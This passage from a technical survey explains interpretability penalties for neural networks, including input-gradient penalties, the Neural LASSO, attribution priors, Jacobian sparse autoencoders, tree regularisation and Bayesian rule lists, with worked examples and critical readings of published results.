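3. It squares the slopes, adds them up, multiplies the sum by λ and adds the result to the loss.
4. It differentiates this total with respect to the weights, which means backpropagating through the calculation in step 2 as well, and then updates the weights.

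Suppose a model has one weight, f(x) = wx, and its loss is (wx − y)²/2. At w = 2, x = 1 and y = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the input is (wx − y)w = 2, so the penalty, which is λ times the slope squared, is 4λ. The derivative of the slope with respect to w is 2wx − y = 3, so the derivative of the squared slope is 2 · 2 · 3 = 12. If λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 1.2 to the original derivative of 1, and the weight shrinks 2.2 times as fast.

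Step 4 involves second derivatives, but the algorithm never needs a separate one for every pair of an input and a weight. Backpropagation finds the derivatives of a single number with respect to all the weights, using a small multiple of the computation needed to calculate that number. The extra computation is therefore not multiplied by the number of inputs. According to Ross, it would be with a direct penalty on the model's curvature, and ImageNet images have over 150,000 inputs.

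Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. The slopes depend on which units are active, and they jump when a unit switches on or off. Double backpropagation treats the pattern of active units as fixed. It can reduce a slope by adjusting the weights of active units, but it doesn't account for how the slope would change if one of them switched off.

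Penalising the squared input gradients makes them small but sets few of them to zero, for the same reason that a Gaussian prior rarely removes weights. The explanations may still become easier to understand. Ross ran a pilot study with 11 people, using images that he had altered by following a network's gradients until the network mistook them for a particular other digit. For handwritten digits, participants found 41.8% of the mistakes reasonable if the network had been trained with a squared gradient penalty, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. For photographs of house numbers, they found 81.5% and 63.3% reasonable. The p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, so the study is only suggestive.

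### The Neural LASSO

Replacing the squares with absolute values gives an L1 penalty, which favours slopes near zero for most features. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *The Neural LASSO*, trained classifiers to minimise

loss(θ) + λ · Σ_d |∂u/∂x_d|, where u = −(1/K) · Σ_k log ŷ_k

averaged over the training examples. K is the number of classes and ŷ_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. The quantity u is lowest when all classes have the same probability, and it rises as the model becomes more certain. The team also tried penalising the slopes of the probabilities and of the log-odds, but found that u worked better.

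The choice has a side effect, which is easiest to see with two classes. Let p be the probability of one class and s = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. Then

∂u/∂x_d = (p − ½) · ∂s/∂x_d

The penalty multiplies each slope of the log-odds by 0.4 when p is 0.9, but only by 0.1 when p is 0.6. A network can therefore lower the penalty by making less certain predictions, without using fewer features. In preliminary experiments, Ross and colleagues noticed that their networks were less certain. The lower certainty may not affect which class the model picks, but it matters to a doctor who reads the output as a risk.

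Soft-thresholding cannot set a slope to exactly zero, because each slope depends on many weights. Ross and colleagues therefore counted "effective features", meaning features whose slope is at least a tenth of the largest slope for that example. They averaged this count over the examples.

They tested the method on six datasets. One was synthetic, with 49 features and six regions. In each region, the correct class depended on the sign of the product of a different pair of features. The others covered incomes in census data, deaths of intensive-care patients with sepsis, posts from two newsgroups, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For the first four, the table gives the AUC on new data, with the number of effective features in brackets.

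| Dataset (number of features) | Linear model, L1 on coefficients | Network, no penalty | Network, L1 on weights | Network, L1 on input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (49) | 0.498 (5) | 0.943 (8) | 0.961 (5) | 0.994 (2) |
| Income (89) | 0.905 (10) | 0.905 (35) | 0.910 (15) | 0.910 (9) |
| Sepsis (47) | 0.807 (23) | 0.708 (35) | 0.816 (27) | 0.827 (20) |
| Newsgroups (5,000) | 0.798 (38) | 0.900 (4,167) | 0.862 (269) | 0.820 (35) |

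The gradient penalty gave the shortest explanations in every row of the table, and on the synthetic data it found the right number of features. On the newsgroup posts it reduced the AUC from 0.900 to 0.820, so a short list of words was not enough to do the task well. The table reports only one penalty strength for each kind of network, so it does not show whether the weight penalty would have predicted better or worse if it had also cut the list to 35 words.

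The comparison with the linear model weakens the practical case. On the sepsis data, the network's AUC was only 0.02 higher, with three fewer features per patient. To get this, a hospital would give up a single set of coefficients that applies to everyone. On the income data, the advantage was even smaller. On the synthetic data, the method does something a linear model cannot, but Ross and colleagues designed the data to show this.

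The results on images were mixed. On the handwritten digits, the number of effective pixels fell from 408 to 166 and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. On the colour photographs, the number of effective inputs barely changed, from 1,472 to 1,432, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.3%. In later experiments on the same photographs, Ross found that an L1 penalty did not produce significantly sparser slopes than a squared penalty. He suggests that using few pixels may not be fully achievable or desirable in complex image tasks. Rudin and colleagues also have doubts about sparse pixels.

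### Short for each case or short for the whole model

In a linear model with the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the slopes are w₁ and w₂ at every point. The L1 penalty on them, averaged over any number of examples, is therefore |w₁| + |w₂|, which is the ordinary lasso penalty. Each feature is then in the explanation of either every prediction or none.

A small ReLU network can behave differently. Take s = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and compare it with the linear model s = 4/3 + (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂, which is the only linear model that gives the same scores at these three points:

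| Point (x₁, x₂) | Score of both models | Slopes of the ReLU network | Slopes of the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (−1, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) |

The average L1 penalty is 2/3 for the network and 4/3 for the linear model, so training with this penalty would favour the network. The network is locally sparse, because each prediction in the table is sensitive to small changes in at most one feature. But it is not globally sparse, because it uses both features across different inputs.

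An L1 penalty on a network's weights does not target either kind of input sparsity. The network stops using a feature only if all of that feature's first-layer weights become zero. On the sepsis data, Ross and colleagues found that the weight penalty tended to disable hidden units instead of features.

Local sparsity lets the explanation differ from case to case. Many laboratory values are dangerous when too high or too low, so the slope of the risk should change sign as the value rises. In the sepsis network, the slopes often varied smoothly with the laboratory value under the gradient penalty, but under the weight penalty they generally kept the same sign throughout, even where that made no clinical sense. Ross and colleagues take the smooth variation as a sign that local explanations can reveal something about the model's overall behaviour.

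For other purposes only global sparsity helps. A hospital that wants to order fewer blood tests needs to know in advance which tests the model never uses. A locally sparse model may need only three results for each patient, but the hospital cannot tell which three until it has all of them. Someone auditing the whole model also has to learn which few tests it uses for which patients.

### A flat slope can hide a dependence

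At (2, −1), the ReLU network above has a slope of zero for x₂, but raising x₂ to 2 would increase the score from 2 to 4. The slope describes only small changes, and this change is large enough to switch on the second unit.

A more extreme example is f(x) = tanh(50x), an S-shaped curve that rises from about −1 to about 1 close to x = 0. Suppose all the training examples have x = 1 or x = −1. The slope at both points is about 7 × 10⁻⁴², which a computer will often round to zero, so the gradient penalty is practically zero. But the output depends only on x, and it changes from −1 to 1 between the two points. This is the saturation problem, which occurs because the function has levelled off at the points where training measures its slope.

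Training can make the problem worse. At x = 1 and x = −1, tanh(x) has a slope of 0.42 and tanh(5x) has a slope of 0.0009. Changing the model from tanh(x) to tanh(5x) lowers the penalty at these data points but increases the difference between their outputs from 1.5 to 2. In this case, minimising the penalty makes the model depend more on the feature instead of removing that dependence.

Ross saw a related failure in a small network with two inputs. When the penalty was much larger than the prediction loss, the network's slopes fell to zero in some regions, usually near the edges of the training data. A penalty on curvature avoided this in his example, but required the extra computation described above. Milder saturation is common in classifiers, because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly changes with the input. This is one reason researchers often penalise the slopes of log-probabilities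 instead.

The problem also affects gradient penalties guided by human annotations, such as the one in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). The model may still use a feature that an expert has ruled out, even if the gradient for that feature is small.

### Averaging gradients along a path

One remedy is to measure the slope at many points between the input and a reference input. Integrated gradients, an existing explanation method, calculates for each feature

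(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where x′ is the reference and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The result is the feature's attribution, its share of the difference between the two outputs. The attributions of all the features add up to exactly that difference, a property known as completeness. For tanh(50x) with x = 1 and x′ = −1, there is only one feature, so its attribution is 2. The path crosses the steep section that the slopes at the two ends miss.

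The choice of reference is a weakness. If the reference is a black image, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so no black pixel can count as important. Using the method in training also takes a lot of computation, since each explanation needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, address both problems with expected gradients:

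φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

The expectation E averages over references x′ drawn from the training data and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If half the training examples in the tanh case are at 1 and half at −1, the attribution at x = 1 is the average of 0 and 2, which is 1. This equals the output at x = 1 minus the average output.

During training, the algorithm can draw one reference and one α per example at each step, which requires only one extra gradient calculation. On a set of skin-cancer images, Erion and colleagues found that this took nearly the same time and memory as a plain gradient penalty, though both were slower than ordinary training. Single draws are noisy, so the method relies on averaging over many examples and steps. In the tanh example, 99.5% of the attribution along the path from −1 to 1 comes from the middle 6%, so most draws give a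 value close to zero.

Erion and colleagues call a penalty on attributions an attribution prior. Their sparsity prior first averages the absolute attribution of each feature over the training examples. It then rewards inequality among these averages, φ̄₁ to φ̄_p, by minimising −2G, where

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (2p · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ)

is the Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income. With three features, G is 0 if their averages are equal, 0.33 if they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.67 if a single feature has everything. Multiplying all the attributions by the same number leaves G unchanged, so a network cannot satisfy this penalty by making every attribution smaller, as it can with an L1 penalty. Because the averages cover all the examples, the sparsity prior aims at global sparsity, whereas the Neural LASSO aims at local sparsity.

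The main test used 35 variables, such as age and laboratory results, from the health records of 13,000 people to predict whether each person would be alive ten years later. To imitate a shortage of data, Erion and colleagues trained on only 100 people, chose the penalty strength with another 100, and repeated this for 200 random samples. The sparsity prior gave a significantly higher AUC and sparser models than no penalty, L1 penalties on the weights or an L1 penalty on the input gradients.

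Both parts of the method, the Gini penalty and the path-averaged "expected" gradients, seem to matter, because the sparsity prior also beat an L1 penalty on expected gradients and a Gini penalty on plain gradients. It beat these two more consistently across the 200 samples than it beat an L1 penalty on all the weights.

The gain in accuracy depends on having little data. In the paper's first version, *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors* (2019), all the methods could reach an AUC of 0.85 on the larger dataset. The sparsity prior's advantage there was concentrating importance in fewer features at the same AUC.

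A different prior, for images, encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy from 93% to 85% but made the network much more resistant to random noise in the images. The loss was this large partly because Erion and colleagues accepted any penalty strength that kept accuracy within 10% of the original. With a limit of 1%, accuracy was 92.5%, but the network became only modestly more resistant to noise.

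A third prior gave related genes similar attributions in a model that predicts how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. It improved predictions significantly, but applying the same prior to plain gradients did not. Replacing the real network of gene relationships with a random one removed the improvement, which suggests that it came from the biological knowledge.

Averaging gradients along a path addresses the saturation problem for differences between inputs that occur in the data, but a zero attribution still doesn't prove that the output is independent of the feature. Suppose f(x) = x and the data are −1, 0 and 1. At x = 0, the references −1 and 1 contribute 1 and −1, which cancel, so the attribution is zero even though the slope is 1 everywhere. The sparsity prior partly avoids this by averaging the absolute values of the attributions over examples, which gives 2/3 here. Erion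 and colleagues claim only that a feature with zero attribution is much less likely to affect predictions than one with a zero slope.

### Jacobian penalties inside language models

A slope with respect to a single word or pixel is a poor explanation of a language model, so recent work penalises slopes between the model's internal parts instead. A function with several outputs has a list of slopes for each output, and the table of these lists is the Jacobian. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) penalise the Jacobian of a single MLP stage.

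They train two sparse autoencoders, one on the activations that enter the MLP and one on those that leave it. Each autoencoder describes the activations with a large set of features, of which only k are active for any token. The objective is

reconstruction error at the input + reconstruction error at the output + (λ/k²) · Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where Jᵢⱼ is the slope of output feature i with respect to input feature j. The aim is for each output feature to depend on only a few input features. Farnik and colleagues compare the alternative to a computer program with a function that takes 32,000 arguments, which would be nearly impossible to reason about.

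With about 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has around a billion entries for every token. But only the entries between active features can be nonzero, and with k = 32 there are at most 1,024. The team also derived a formula that calculates these entries with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) cites this work as evidence that such penalties are practical for large models, and describes the training as about twice as slow. But two ordinary autoencoders would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty seems to add about a tenth to the training time.

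At a moderate λ, the Jacobian became far sparser, while the reconstructions were only slightly worse. A language model could describe the features about as well as those of ordinary autoencoders. When Farnik and colleagues applied their method to a language model with random weights, the Jacobian was much less sparse, which suggests that the penalty picks up structure learned in training.

They tested the saturation problem directly. For pairs of active features in the larger Pythia-410m, they lowered the input feature by 1, a substantial change since the median value is 2.5, and compared the effect with the slope. The slope predicted the size of the effect almost exactly for 97.7% of the pairs. This is much better evidence than a small slope alone, but the remaining 2.3% would be about 24 of the 1,024 pairs for a typical token. Some of these exceptions stay flat up to a threshold and then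 jump, as tanh(50x) does. Lowering a feature by 1 also doesn't show what happens when it switches off completely.

The method covers one MLP at a time and leaves out attention. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs of features generally interpretable, but left it to later work to study properly what the connections mean. The penalty selects a simpler description of a finished language model without changing its weights, whereas the Neural LASSO and attribution priors change the model that makes the predictions.

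## Penalising the size of the decision tree that imitates the network

A doctor can use a list of input gradients to see which measurements mattered for one patient, but not to work out what the network would predict for the next. A small decision tree allows both. Wu and colleagues therefore penalise a network according to the size of the decision tree that imitates it, a method they call tree regularisation. The result is still a network, but training favours networks that a small tree can copy closely.

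### Average path length

To calculate the penalty, the algorithm runs the network on the training examples and turns each predicted probability into a yes or a no. It fits an ordinary decision tree to these answers instead of the true outcomes, and prunes branches that don't reduce the error on held-out examples. It then counts the questions each example passes through to reach a prediction. The mean of these counts, called the average path length, is the interpretability penalty Ω(θ).

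Suppose a tree predicts whether patients will need a ventilator. It first checks whether the patient is fully conscious, and predicts no for the 70% who are. For the other 30%, it also checks blood oxygen. The average path length is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 checks.

Wu and colleagues chose average path length because a person simulating a tree answers only the questions on one path. A long branch that few cases reach hardly affects the average. If 1% of patients went on to a chain of ten more questions, the tree would grow from 2 questions to 12, but the average path length would rise to at most 1.4. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) also tried penalising the total number of nodes, but the results were worse, partly because the node count varied more during training and was harder to predict.

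### A penalty without a gradient

Gradient descent cannot use the average path length directly. Suppose a small change in the weights lowers one patient's predicted probability from 0.58 to 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is still yes, so the tree and its average path length of 1.3 stay the same. If another change takes the probability from 0.501 to 0.499, the answer flips and the average path length may jump. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no direction for adjusting the weights.

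Wu and colleagues get around this with a surrogate, a second and much smaller network that takes all the weights of the main network as its input and estimates the average path length. Its training data are pairs of a weight vector θⱼ and the true average path length Ω(θⱼ) of the tree fitted to the network with those weights. The surrogate Ω̂ minimises

Σⱼ (Ω(θⱼ) − Ω̂(θⱼ))²

plus a small penalty on its own weights. The main network then minimises loss(θ) + λ · Ω̂(θ). Because the surrogate is smooth, backpropagation through it gives a slope for every weight of the main network.

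The main network for the sepsis data has 41,400 weights, but the surrogate typically learned from about 100 pairs on real datasets. It can hardly learn from so few examples how weights determine tree size in general. It only has to be accurate near the main network's current weights, although those keep changing.

Wu and colleagues keep it accurate in three ways:

- They draw random weight vectors, fit a tree for each and add the results to the training pairs. This helps most at the beginning, when the main network has supplied few pairs.
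- They train several copies of the main network from different random starting points without the penalty, and add the weights from those runs.
- They discard pairs from all but the most recent epochs (passes through the training data) and retrain the surrogate at regular intervals, every 25 epochs on the real datasets.

A surrogate with 25 hidden units followed the true path length well, but one with 100 was extremely accurate for a few iterations and then quickly got worse. In 2021 Wu and colleagues also reported trying methods without a surrogate, such as search algorithms and estimating slopes from small perturbations. These either needed too much computation or got stuck in poor solutions that depended on the starting point.

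The extra computation is moderate if the surrogate isn't retrained too often. On the speech data described below, an epoch took 3,977 seconds when it included retraining, compared with 2,116 seconds for the same network with a penalty on squared weights. Retraining once every 25 epochs brings the average to 2,191 seconds. On the sepsis data, an epoch with retraining took about two and a half times as long as one without the method. The surrogate also makes theoretical guarantees difficult. If the weights change suddenly, its estimates may be wrong, and training may take poor steps until the next retraining.

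### Tests against other penalties

The first test used points in a square, with a curve separating the two classes and some wrong labels near the curve. Strong L1 and squared-weight penalties made the network's boundary nearly straight, which was too simple to be accurate. A sloping line is also hard for a decision tree to imitate, because each question concerns only one feature and the tree has to approximate the slope in steps. Tree regularisation produced boundaries made of horizontal and vertical segments, which gave a higher AUC than the other penalties at average path lengths below 5.

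Most of the other tests used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps in their hidden units. In a synthetic dataset of 100 sequences, each step had 14 yes-or-no features, and the correct answer was yes only if the first feature was on and a hidden process was in a particular state. With tree regularisation, the network reached an AUC of about 0.9 at an average path length of 10, while networks trained with the other penalties matched it only at path lengths over 25. Under a strong penalty, the tree had only three questions, one about the first feature and two about features that give evidence of the hidden state. In ten runs from different starting points, seven trees had the same structure and the other three were similar. With a very weak penalty, the trees varied widely.

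The real datasets were hourly records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, records of hospital visits by patients with HIV, and recordings of English speech, in which the network had to detect consonants such as "b" that stop the flow of air. The table shows the gain in AUC over L1 and squared-weight penalties at the same average path length.

| Task | Data | Average path length | Gain in AUC | Fidelity of the tree |
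|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, five outcomes | 11,786 patients | 2–10 | 0.05–0.1 | 0.81–0.93 |
| HIV, low immune-cell count | 53,236 patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 0.84 |
| HIV, not taking drugs as directed | same patients | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.90 |
| Speech, stop consonants | 630 speakers | 20–30 | 0.05–0.1 | 0.85 |

Wu and colleagues also report that tree-regularised networks usually predicted better than decision trees of equal path length trained directly on the data.

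### Compared with an unconstrained network

The abstract describes the method as easier to simulate "without sacrificing predictive power". That holds against the other penalties at equal path length, but not against a network free of any penalty. The appendix gives these figures for speech, where the path length of a network is that of the tree imitating it:

| Speech model | AUC | Average path length |
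|---|---|---|
| Network, 75 hidden units, no penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| Same network, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| Same network, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Same network, λ = 1,000 | 0.708 | 17.2 |
| Network, 5 hidden units, no penalty | 0.945 | 49.3 |
| Network, 1 hidden unit, no penalty | 0.917 | 42.6 |
| Standalone decision tree | 0.867 | 59.2 |

The values of λ are large because the objective sums the loss over all examples instead of averaging it. Cutting the path length from 69 to 28 lowered the AUC by 0.06, and cutting it much further ruined the model. A path of 28 questions is still too long, and Wu and colleagues concede that the speech model is not interpretable. They estimate that people may be able to simulate trees with an average path length of up to 10, but that this becomes extremely difficult or impossible beyond 20. Nobody tested these estimates by timing people using the trees.

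On the sepsis data, a mild penalty (λ = 70) reduced the total path length for the five outcomes from 94 to 61, and the AUC was slightly higher for every outcome. At λ = 2,000 the total was 48, but the AUC for predicting ventilation had fallen from 0.878 to 0.834.

Using fewer hidden units without a penalty can also produce small trees and takes less computation. The same appendix reports results for this approach, but the main comparison omits them. A sepsis network with 5 hidden units and no penalty had a total path length of 45, slightly shorter than that of the 100-unit network at λ = 2,000, and a higher AUC for all five outcomes, including 0.880 for ventilation. On speech, the unpenalised 5-unit network also beat the 75-unit network at λ = 5, which had an AUC of 0.930 and a path length of 56. On HIV, however, the 5-unit network had longer paths than the strongly penalised network and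 a much lower AUC for mortality. None of the small networks combined a good AUC with the shortest paths, such as the 28 questions on speech. The case for tree regularisation is therefore strongest where the tree has to be very small, and a fair test of it should include small networks without a penalty.

Another option is to combine the network with a model that people can already inspect. Wu and colleagues paired a recurrent network with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each time step to one of a fixed number of states. The recurrent network only had to correct the hidden Markov model's errors, and only the recurrent network was penalised. On speech, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.929 at an average path length of 10. But that path length excludes the hidden Markov model, which had 50 states. A tree imitating a stand-alone 50-state hidden Markov model had an average path length of 64,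 so much of the complexity had moved to a part that the penalty doesn't cover.

### What a clinician made of the trees

Wu and colleagues showed the sepsis trees to a specialist in treating the condition. The tree for ventilation used the oxygen supplied to the patient, breathing rate, carbon dioxide and blood oxygen, and he found this sensible because all four concern breathing. The tree for death in hospital surprised him because it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure. These predictions led to hypotheses about variables missing from the records that might have affected the training. He said the trees helped him understand what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them.

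A doctor can spot this kind of error, but a list of important features would hide it, since age and organ function belong on any such list. But this is one expert's impression, and nobody tested whether he could predict the network's answers. Death in hospital was also the outcome with the lowest fidelity, 0.81, which means the tree and the network disagreed on nearly one case in five. A strange branch may therefore come from the tree instead of the network, and checking would require running the network on patients from that branch.

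### When the tree and the network disagree

If the tree and the network disagree about a patient, the tree's path leads to a prediction the network did not make. Some of the disagreement in the sequence tasks probably arises because the published trees use only data from the current time step, while the recurrent network also uses its memory of earlier ones.

Wu and colleagues don't aim for perfect fidelity, because a network that always agreed with a small tree would be no better than the tree. Any advantage must come from cases where the two models differ. They suggest running both models on every case. If the answers agree, a person can reach the network's prediction by following the tree, and if not, the prediction deserves extra caution. This warning is useful, but the doctor still has no simple explanation for the cases that give the hospital a reason to use a network.

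Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. A network and a tree can reach the same answer for different reasons, and if one answer is very common, they will often agree just because both give it. In the published tree for the highest dose of drugs that raise blood pressure, the network had given the same answer for 99,243 of 100,852 hourly records. A tree that always gave that answer would match the network on 98.4% of those records. The reported fidelity for this outcome, 0.93, comes from a smaller network and different patients, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a fidelity score means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant answer.

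Another limit is that fidelity depends on the cases in the sample. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from complete fidelity over every possible input, which is much harder to establish. Even for ensembles of decision trees, which are simpler to analyse than networks, deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to the ensemble is NP-hard.

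A hospital could avoid the problem by discarding the network and using the imitating tree. In a test on one sepsis outcome, Wu and colleagues found that trees taken from penalised networks predicted better at short path lengths than trees trained directly on the data. The network would then only help find a good tree. The hospital would lose any accuracy the network has beyond the tree, and the approach would compete with methods that learn a short list of rules without a network.

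### A separate tree for each region

A single small tree may imitate a network poorly if the network handles very different kinds of cases. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) addresses this by dividing the inputs into regions, each with its own tree, and the 2021 paper develops the method further. The regions have to be known before training. For sepsis, physicians suggested defining them by either three levels of organ failure or five types of intensive-care unit.

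The regional method penalises the largest average path length among the regions rather than the more obvious choice, their sum, because the sum can reward the network for becoming useless in one region. Suppose two regions have average path lengths of 2 and 6. If the network starts to give every patient in the first region the same answer, the tree needs no questions there and the sum falls from 8 to 6. The largest length stays at 6, so penalising it doesn't reward this change.

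Penalising only the largest length made training slow and unstable, because reducing the length in one region could increase it in another, and the algorithm would alternate between them. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with sparsemax, a function that spreads a total weight of 1 over the largest values and gives the rest exactly zero. For lengths of 5.4, 5 and 2, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the penalty applies to the two complex regions at once and not to the simple one.

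Each region also needs its own surrogate. Depending on the settings, these surrogates could fail to predict the path lengths, and repeated runs often ended in different solutions. The random weight vectors and restarts that had helped with a single tree now added "more noise than signal". Wu and colleagues replaced them with random mixtures of the main network's recent weights, such as 50% of one vector, 30% of another and 20% of a third, and calculated the true path length for each mixture. This reduced the surrogates' mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. In a separate comparison, fixing the random seed of the tree-fitting algorithm, so that the same answers always gave the same tree, reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.024.

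On four public datasets and the sepsis and HIV data, the regional penalty gave the best predictions at short path lengths, with an average fidelity of 89%. The results on the public datasets need some caution. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept training after the networks had begun to overfit, so the network without a penalty did worse than it would in normal use. They also used a clustering algorithm to define the regions in these datasets, so a person would have to work out which of five clusters a case belongs to before choosing a tree, and the path length doesn't include that step.

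The medical regions are easier to use. For the sepsis patients with the most organ failure, the tree for ventilation had a single split, on the patient's level of consciousness. For those with the least, it split on oxygen instead. An intensive-care physician who looked at nine such trees said that the regions matched his own categories of patients. He asked for oxygen to appear higher in one tree, and suggested redefining the regions to account for whether a patient was on a ventilator. The drawback is that each outcome needs a separate tree for every region.

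Wu and colleagues also tried the single-tree version on images. A tree that splits on individual pixels would mean little to a person, so the team divided each image into boxes of several sizes and used the average brightness of each box as an input to the tree. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the penalised networks were more accurate than the alternatives at low to middle path lengths. The team doubts that plain boxes would be enough for more complex photographs.

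### Later work

*An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) applies the method to predicting whether an electricity grid will remain stable after a disturbance. The imitating tree draws on expert knowledge and can contain nonlinear formulas, which lets it follow the network more closely than a tree with only linear formulas. The tree and the network still differed widely in performance, so the training penalises the tree's average depth, using a surrogate that estimates the depth from the network's weights. After each epoch, the algorithm fits a new tree and adds the network's weights and the tree's average depth to the surrogate's training data.

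Other researchers train the tree itself with gradient descent, which avoids both the surrogate and the problem of fidelity. In a soft decision tree, each question gives probabilities of going left or right, such as 80% and 20%, instead of a definite answer, and the prediction combines the leaves at the ends of all the paths. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so their gradients can be computed. But each question usually combines many features in a weighted sum, and each prediction may depend on many leaves, so the tree is no longer easy to follow by hand.

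Penalties can reduce both kinds of complexity. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains soft trees to plan bridge maintenance, with an L1 penalty on the weights in each question, then converts them into ordinary trees with definite answers. A question with one remaining feature becomes a normal decision-tree question. The algorithm deletes questions whose weights are all close to zero and paths whose conditions contradict each other. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) penalises predictions that spread over many leaves. On small colour photographs, a score measuring how far five leaves account for half of a prediction's weight rose from 0.10 to 0.85.

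*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) rewards each question in the tree for concentrating its weight on a few features. On a wine dataset, the effective number of features per question fell from 8.94 to 1.54, and accuracy fell from 100.0% to 93.9%. On handwritten digits, the number fell from 45.28 to 9.06, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. All figures are averages over five runs. Nine features in one question are still a lot for a person to combine by hand. Yang's trees also keep their probabilistic branches, unlike Wu and colleagues' trees, so a reader may have to follow several paths for a single prediction.

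## Bayesian rule lists

One way to avoid disagreements between a network and the tree that imitates it is to learn a small, readable model directly and use it to make the predictions. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, do this with decision lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. One of their lists gives the probability that a person on the Titanic survived:

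1. If the person is male and adult, 21%.
2. Otherwise, if the person is in third class, 44%.
3. Otherwise, if the person is in first class, 96%.
4. Otherwise, 88%.

A man in first class gets 21%, because rule 1 applies to him and the list stops there. A rule captures the cases for which it is the first to apply. The last line is the default rule, which covers everyone left over.

Every rule list has the same if-then form, so training only has to keep the list short. Bayesian Rule Lists, a method by Letham and colleagues, does this with a prior, so the posterior probability of each possible list depends on how well it fits the data and how short and simple it is.

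### Mining the candidates

The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent, which contains one or more conditions. "Diabetes and heart disease", for example, has two. Before list-building starts, a standard data-mining algorithm collects candidate antecedents by finding every combination of features that has at most a chosen number of conditions and at least a chosen support, which is the share of cases the combination applies to.

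This step removes most of the possibilities. The stroke study described below used 4,146 drugs and diagnoses, which form about 8.6 million pairs. With a minimum support of 10% and at most two conditions, about 2,200 antecedents remained. From then on, the algorithm uses only a record of which antecedents are true of each patient, so the computation depends on the number of antecedents, not the number of features. But 2,200 antecedents still form about 10²⁰ ordered lists of six rules, too many to score individually.

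### The prior on lists

The prior describes a random procedure for writing a list:

1. Draw the number of rules, m, from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. This is a standard distribution for counts.
2. For each rule, draw the number of conditions, c, from another Poisson distribution with parameter κ, leaving out values for which no candidates remain.
3. Choose the antecedent at random from the unused candidates with c conditions.

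The designer sets μ to the number of rules the list should have and κ to the number of conditions per rule. (The paper writes λ and η for them, but this λ is not a penalty strength.) The prior probability of a list d is then

p(d) = p(m) · Πⱼ p(cⱼ) · (1/nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of unused candidates with cⱼ conditions when the procedure reaches rule j.

The Poisson distribution alone penalises length mildly. Adding the m-th rule multiplies p(m) by μ/m, so if μ is 3, the sixth rule halves it and the tenth multiplies it by 0.3. The factor 1/nⱼ penalises length much more strongly. If there are 2,000 candidates of the right size, each extra rule divides the prior probability by 2,000, which is a penalty of about 7.6 per rule after taking the negative logarithm, as for the priors on weights. The penalty grows with the number of candidates, which is reasonable because a larger pool is more likely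 to contain an antecedent that fits the data by chance.

### The outcome at each rule

Each rule, including the default, has its own unknown rate of the outcome, such as the share of captured patients who will have a stroke. Letham and colleagues give this rate a uniform prior, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the data come in. If the rule captures N₁ patients with a stroke and N₀ without, the predicted risk is

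(N₁ + 1) / (N₁ + N₀ + 2)

For nine strokes among ten patients, the estimated risk is 10/12, or 83%, slightly below the raw 90%. The posterior also gives an interval for the risk, which narrows as the rule captures more patients.

To compare lists, the algorithm needs the probability of the observed outcomes without fixing the rates. It averages the likelihood over all possible rates, which gives the marginal likelihood of one group:

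∫₀¹ θ^N₁ (1 − θ)^N₀ dθ = N₁! N₀! / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)!

Here θ is the rate. The likelihood of the whole list is the product of its rules' marginal likelihoods, and the posterior is proportional to that likelihood times the prior. For groups of the same size, the marginal likelihood is higher the more one outcome dominates.

### The evidence for one extra rule

Suppose there are 20 patients, ten of whom had a stroke. A list with only the default rule puts them all in one group, with a marginal likelihood of

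10! · 10! / 21! = 1/3,879,876

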